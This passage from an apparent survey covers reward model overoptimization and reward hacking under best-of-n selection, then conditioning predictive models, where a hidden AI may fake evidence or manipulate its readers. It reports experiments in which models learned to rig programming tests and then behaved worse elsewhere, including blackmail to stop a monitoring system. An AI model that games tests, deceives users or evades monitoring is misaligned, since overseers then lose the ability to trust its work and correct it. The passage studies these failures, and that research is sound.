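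Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. On 16,000 answers written by a language model, one of them gave roughly normally distributed scores, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only a few hundredths, and the sequence was so improbable that this would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence from the language model.

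This is reassuring for moderate selection, but 16,000 samples provide little evidence about events rarer than one in 16,000, or about 14 bits of selection. The favourable result also requires errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues caution that they probably are not in practice.

#### How much selection the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the useful amount of pressure grows with the data used to train the scorer. They model answers as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. A scorer learns from M comparisons between answers, and K is the allowed KL divergence in nats. They prove that:

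gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more selection can't raise this ceiling. More data raises it very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this using best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers, a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, and scorers of up to 4 billion parameters. The highest true reward grew roughly with √(log M), and exponential tilting gave a similar pattern. For the smallest scorer, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. They found each peak using the judge's scores, which a developer with only the scorer wouldn't have.

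#### Avoiding the fall

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking by the same pattern: past some threshold, true reward falls while measured reward and KL divergence keep rising. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n suffers from reward hacking when n is large. The method can be optimal with an ideal n, but only if the original model assigns enough probability to good answers. The paper also proposes a more pessimistic selection method and proves that its performance doesn't degrade as n grows.

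In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge methods by how often their answers win a pairwise comparison instead of by average reward. Best-of-n is still vulnerable to reward hacking under this measure, but they propose a simple variant that provably eliminates it. They also prove that earlier alternatives are suboptimal for winning comparisons.

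Carey tested quantilizers on agents that act over many steps. He trained networks to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations (the filtered behaviour cloning described earlier) and compared them with reinforcement learning agents trained on a flawed score. In a pinball game, for example, the reinforcement learning agent earned points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want.

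The quantilizers had better true performance than the reinforcement learning agents in all three environments. They substantially outperformed plain imitation only in Hopper, when they kept the top 1% of demonstrations, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was the pinball game, the only environment where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points out that a trained network only approximates a quantilizer, so it can fall short of the guarantee.

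## Whose behaviour does a success-conditioned language model predict?

A success-conditioned language model predicts the behaviour of whoever was most likely to have produced that success. For an ordinary request, this is usually a competent person. For work beyond any person's ability, it may be an AI system with unknown aims. Where success is easy to fake, it may be someone who faked it. In experiments, training on success has made a model favour one learned character over another, which also changed its behaviour on other tasks. The argument about AI authors assumes that a model carefully infers who wrote a text, and it is much less certain that current models do this.

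### How a condition changes the likely author

*Conditioning Predictive Models* compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the process that turns events into training text. People write things down, some of their writing reaches the internet, and developers collect and filter it. Predicting that text well requires some model of the hidden events behind it, including who wrote each document and why.

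Conditioning on a piece of text changes the probabilities of its possible causes. For example, if someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably there today. The inference also depends on the information the model already has. If a man leaves the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family. Given the added information that he grew up in the Bay Area, an earthquake might be a better explanation.

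A user can condition a language model only on text, so the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" doesn't guarantee that the text below it will solve the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Given this title, GPT-3.5 wrote that no single solution exists. When the page was labelled as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model wrote a report that claimed to present one. The label made a more ambitious author likely, but it is unclear whether the report was the model's best attempt or only an imitation of a confident document.

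### Why a higher standard points to an AI author

An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from top human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. *Conditioning Predictive Models* predicts the same change in other fields as AI systems improve and more of their writing enters the training data.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the likely author can change. Suppose that of every 100,000 research papers, ordinary researchers write 98,990, exceptional researchers write 1,000 and a very capable AI system writes 10. The middle columns give each author's chance of meeting a standard:

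| Standard | Ordinary researcher | Exceptional researcher | AI system | Probability that the AI system wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 50% | 90% | 100% | 0.02% |
| Excellent | 0.1% | 20% | 100% | 3% |
| Best of the decade | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 90% | 45% |
| Beyond any known human work | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 98% |

At the highest standard, we expect about 5.1 papers to qualify, 5 of them by the AI system. Conditioning can make something rare at most 1/P(S) times as likely, but that limit doesn't prevent the AI system's papers from making up nearly all of the qualifying ones here, because qualifying papers are even rarer than papers by the AI system.

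The AI system may be unsafe. If it wanted to manipulate people, it could publish impressive work designed to mislead them, and a model that predicts its writing would produce misleading work too. Suppose a fifth of the AI papers in the example are misleading in this way at every standard. The chance of getting one then rises from 0.004% at the lowest standard to about 20% at the highest.

The training data need not contain any writing by such a system. The model only has to give some probability to one existing. The model also doesn't have to be as capable as the system it imitates. The paper points out that we shouldn't trust a researcher who was trying hard to do what a malign superintelligence would do, even if the researcher had only human abilities. A poor imitation would presumably be less dangerous, but it could still give bad advice.

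A good predictor will rarely imitate dangerous AI systems unless they are likely to exist, in which case it may imitate them often. This makes it hard for conditioning to reduce the overall danger from AI. Conditioning helps only if the user can find conditions under which these systems are unlikely to have written the text.

### Conditions that might keep the author human

*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers several such conditions, along with other precautions:

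| Proposal | How it might help | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only proofs that a program can check | A harmful answer might not pass | Few useful answers take this form, and the checker may have flaws |
| Predict only the near future | Nobody has had time to build a powerful AI | A great advance in a short time is itself suspicious |
| Condition on a disaster that sets AI back, such as a nuclear war | Fewer AI systems could be the author | A powerful AI may already exist and could fake the evidence |
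| Train on older text and predict the past | Powerful AI was less likely then | This gives up recent data and many useful questions |
| Condition on developers using a safer way to build AI | An AI author would more likely be safe | Someone first has to know which way is safer |
| Ask the model which condition to use | People could more plausibly answer this than solve alignment | That answer may also come from a predicted AI |
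| Split the work into many modest requests | Each answer could plausibly come from a person | More requests give more chances of a bad answer, and feeding answers into later requests makes those less plausible |
| Remove AI writing from the training data | The model may learn to predict only people | Some AI writing will get through, and an AI could persuade people to write for it |
| Ask only for what people could do | A human author stays likely | This gives up work beyond human ability |

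The possibility that a powerful AI already exists limits most of these proposals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a hidden AI that would fake whatever evidence the user conditions on. If the evidence would otherwise have a probability of 1 in 10, conditioning on it raises the probability of the hidden AI to only about 1%. If it would otherwise have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the hidden AI becomes the likely explanation:

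0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001) = 0.91

Adding more signs of a human author can make this worse, because each detail makes a real human author less probable, while the hidden AI could fake that detail too.

The paper recommends trying increasingly demanding conditions and stopping when the answers stop improving. Asking for more than the model can do increases the risk without producing better work. Despite these problems, the paper calls conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models.

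### Predictions that make themselves true

Suppose a model forecasts whether a company's share price will fall, and investors act on the forecast. If it gives a high probability of a fall, many of them sell, and the price falls 95% of the time. If it gives a low probability, they keep their shares, and the price falls 10% of the time. A published forecast of either 95% or 10% would therefore be correct.

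A model that chose the forecast with the lower expected error would choose the crash. With these invented numbers, the expected cross-entropy loss is 0.20 nats for the 95% forecast and 0.33 nats for the 10% forecast, because the crash is more predictable. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that such a model would make the world more predictable, but not necessarily better. People might reject plans that are forecast to go badly, but that would push the model towards futures that merely look good. In the share example, even a forecast of a bad outcome can come true, because each investor gains by selling first.

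Ordinary training doesn't determine whether a model would behave this way. The model learned from existing text that its predictions never influenced, so training neither rewarded nor penalised it for taking such influence into account.

One proposed remedy is for users to promise to ignore the prediction whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, then condition the model on that result, so that the prediction has no readers to influence. But the model might give some probability to an AI having tampered with the generator, and other predictors might still respond to what they expect the model to predict. The paper concludes that users probably have to condition on a world with no powerful AI, not just one with no malign AI.

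### Records that only look like success

The training data contains only observations of success, so a model may learn to produce those observations without the success itself. *Conditioning Predictive Models* borrows an example in which a camera films a diamond in a vault. A thief could steal the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera so that the footage looks the same. A planner that conditions on footage of the diamond in the vault would count this theft as a success.

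Faked success, like nonsense that a model mislabels as success, matters more as real success becomes rarer. If one programmer in 1,000 rigs the tests and honest work passes once in 1,000 attempts, about half the passes are rigged. If the task is impossible, all of them are. Better prediction doesn't solve this problem, because a perfect predictor would reproduce the rigging too.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied what else a model learns when only cheating succeeds. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. The prompt hinted at both tricks. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, reinforcement learning raised its cheating rate to nearly 100%.

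The researchers then tested the models in other situations, such as one where they could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system. Models that had learned to cheat on the programming problems behaved worse than those that hadn't.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers an explanation for this kind of result. On this account, a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and later training supplies evidence about which one the assistant is. Training on an answer raises the probability of characters who would give that answer to that prompt. Someone who rigs tests is more likely to be dishonest in other ways, so training a model to rig tests makes the assistant more like a dishonest person.

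If this is right, a prompt that permits cheating should reduce the effect, because cheating with permission reveals little about character. Jose and Stastny tried this and found that the model still learned to cheat, but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to. They cite a 2026 replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from such prompts, so the result may depend on the model or the tasks.

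They also tried to change the model's view of cheating in advance, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that described it as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model's responses then favoured cheating, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, the model scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. The documents had already made it behave worse in the monitoring scenario before reinforcement learning, but the final difference remained when the researchers excluded that scenario.

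Another set of documents linked cheating to consequentialism, the view that an action's results determine whether it is right. After the model was trained on these documents and learned to cheat, its answers to moral questions contained more consequentialist reasoning. Jose and Stastny suggest that synthetic documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one. A model's statements about cheating may therefore be a poor predictor of the character that later training selects. The experiments used only one model and one set of problems.

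### Choosing between two known characters

Researchers can't easily list the characters in an ordinary model. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* by training a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on two characters they had invented. They used multiple-choice questions that began with the label A or B. "Alice" answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while "Bob" does the reverse. Every answer begins with the character's name.

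After supervised training on an equal mixture of the two, the model answered as each about half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning using only questions labelled A, with a reward for correct answers:

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers as Alice | About 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Correct under label A | 40% | 63% |
| Correct under label B | 40% | 0% |

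Question difficulty doesn't explain the model's failure under label B, because the questions were the same under both labels. Rewarding answers under label B instead made the model act as Bob and refuse under label A.

Conditioning each prompt separately would not have caused the refusals. Bob never answers correctly under label A, so conditioning on a correct answer there leaves only Alice. That gives no reason to change the answers under label B, where the model could have kept answering as Bob half the time. The network seems to have learned a single choice of character for both labels, so rewarding Alice's answers under label A also made her the default under label B.

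The paper's mathematical model builds in this shared choice. It treats the overall policy as a weighted mixture of fixed policies and lets training change only the weights:

π(y | x) = w₁ π₁(y | x) + w₂ π₂(y | x) + …

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and each w is the weight of one policy. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that gradient ascent on the average reward reduces the weight of every policy to zero except those with the highest reward. If several policies tie for the highest reward, those that started with more weight increase their share relative to the others, as the more common kind of correct median function did.

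The researchers always took the model's most probable answer, so the accuracy figures exaggerate small differences between Alice's and Bob's probabilities. In preliminary runs with random sampling, accuracy under label A rose from 30% to 60%, the doubling we would expect when Alice's share goes from half to all.

In a larger version, the researchers trained one model on 20 characters, each of which answered under three of six labels. Rewarding correct answers under labels A, D and F selected the one character that answered under all three, and accuracy under the other three labels fell to zero.

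Another version labelled the questions with years. Its three characters had cut-off years of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and each refused questions from after its cut-off. The model mostly followed the 2024 character at first, then the 2025 character after training on questions from that year, and the 2026 character after another round of training. Accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero. None of the characters answered those questions, so changing the weight on each character could not have helped.

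The basic result also held for other models, with up to 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of questions replaced the artificial labels. Barzdukas and colleagues present their work as proof that such failures are possible. They struggled to remove all the artificial features of the experiment at once, and they don't claim that ordinary training works the same way.

### Do current models infer who wrote a text?

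One objection to the argument about AI authors is that language models may not reason carefully about where text comes from. *Conditioning Predictive Models* itself reports mixed evidence. GPT-3.5 often classified newspaper articles as fake when they were dated after 2022, but it could classify the same article as fake when dated 2050 and genuine when dated 2100. It also missed obvious clues, such as snow in New York in July. In another test, it wrote an essay about the future of AI and attributed it to "an AI writer" at the end, but its earlier training as an assistant may have made that more likely.

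These results come from old models, and there is reason to expect more capable ones to do better, because knowing the author helps predict the text. A model can also select a character without reasoning explicitly about authorship, as in the Alice and Bob experiment, where reward was enough.

The evidence that a model would go further and imitate a hidden superintelligence is indirect. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a common example from stories about dangerous AI. They consider it extremely implausible that the model's post-training encouraged this goal. They also cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, in which more descriptions of harmful AI in the pretraining data made the assistant more harmful and more descriptions of good AI made it better. Models seem to borrow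 from descriptions of AI, but neither result shows that asking for exceptional work makes them do so.

Another objection is that a condition unlike anything in the training data may not lead the model to predict the writing of any coherent author. The model might treat an implausible title as fiction, or as a prompt written to test it. When Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, it continued with computer code, apparently because programs use that text as a placeholder.

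*Conditioning Predictive Models* replies that users can supply more evidence that a document is genuine, such as dates, web addresses and reviews from reliable sources. Developers also have commercial reasons to fix these failures, since a model that only writes longer prompts is useless. But adding unlikely details again raises the problem that a hidden AI could fake them all.

A third objection is that heavily trained assistants may no longer be pure predictors. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless probability problem and a program for poisoning a city's water, and cut the message off just before the result. Claude continued it with the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. The same preference appeared across 50 versions of the test, whereas the model before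 assistant training usually gave each result about half the probability. A pure predictor would not favour either result, because the assistant's preferences don't affect the coin.

Marks and colleagues conclude that treating all later training as conditioning is somewhat too strong. But much of the original predictor seems to remain. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it continued the text as part of a data file. They also cite a study in which fewer than 1% of a trained assistant's internal features were new.

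An intermediate possibility is that later training adds a simple mechanism that chooses between personas. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could switch to a persona whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. That persona would be honest in saying it didn't know, but the assistant as a whole would still deceive its users.

More reinforcement learning could produce goals that don't come from any persona. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples, so they can develop goal-directed behaviour without imitating anyone. Marks and colleagues expect much heavier reinforcement learning to create more opportunities for language models to do the same. They say personas did not seem to become a worse guide to assistants' behaviour during 2025, when reinforcement learning grew substantially,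 but they base this on experience with the models rather than measurement.
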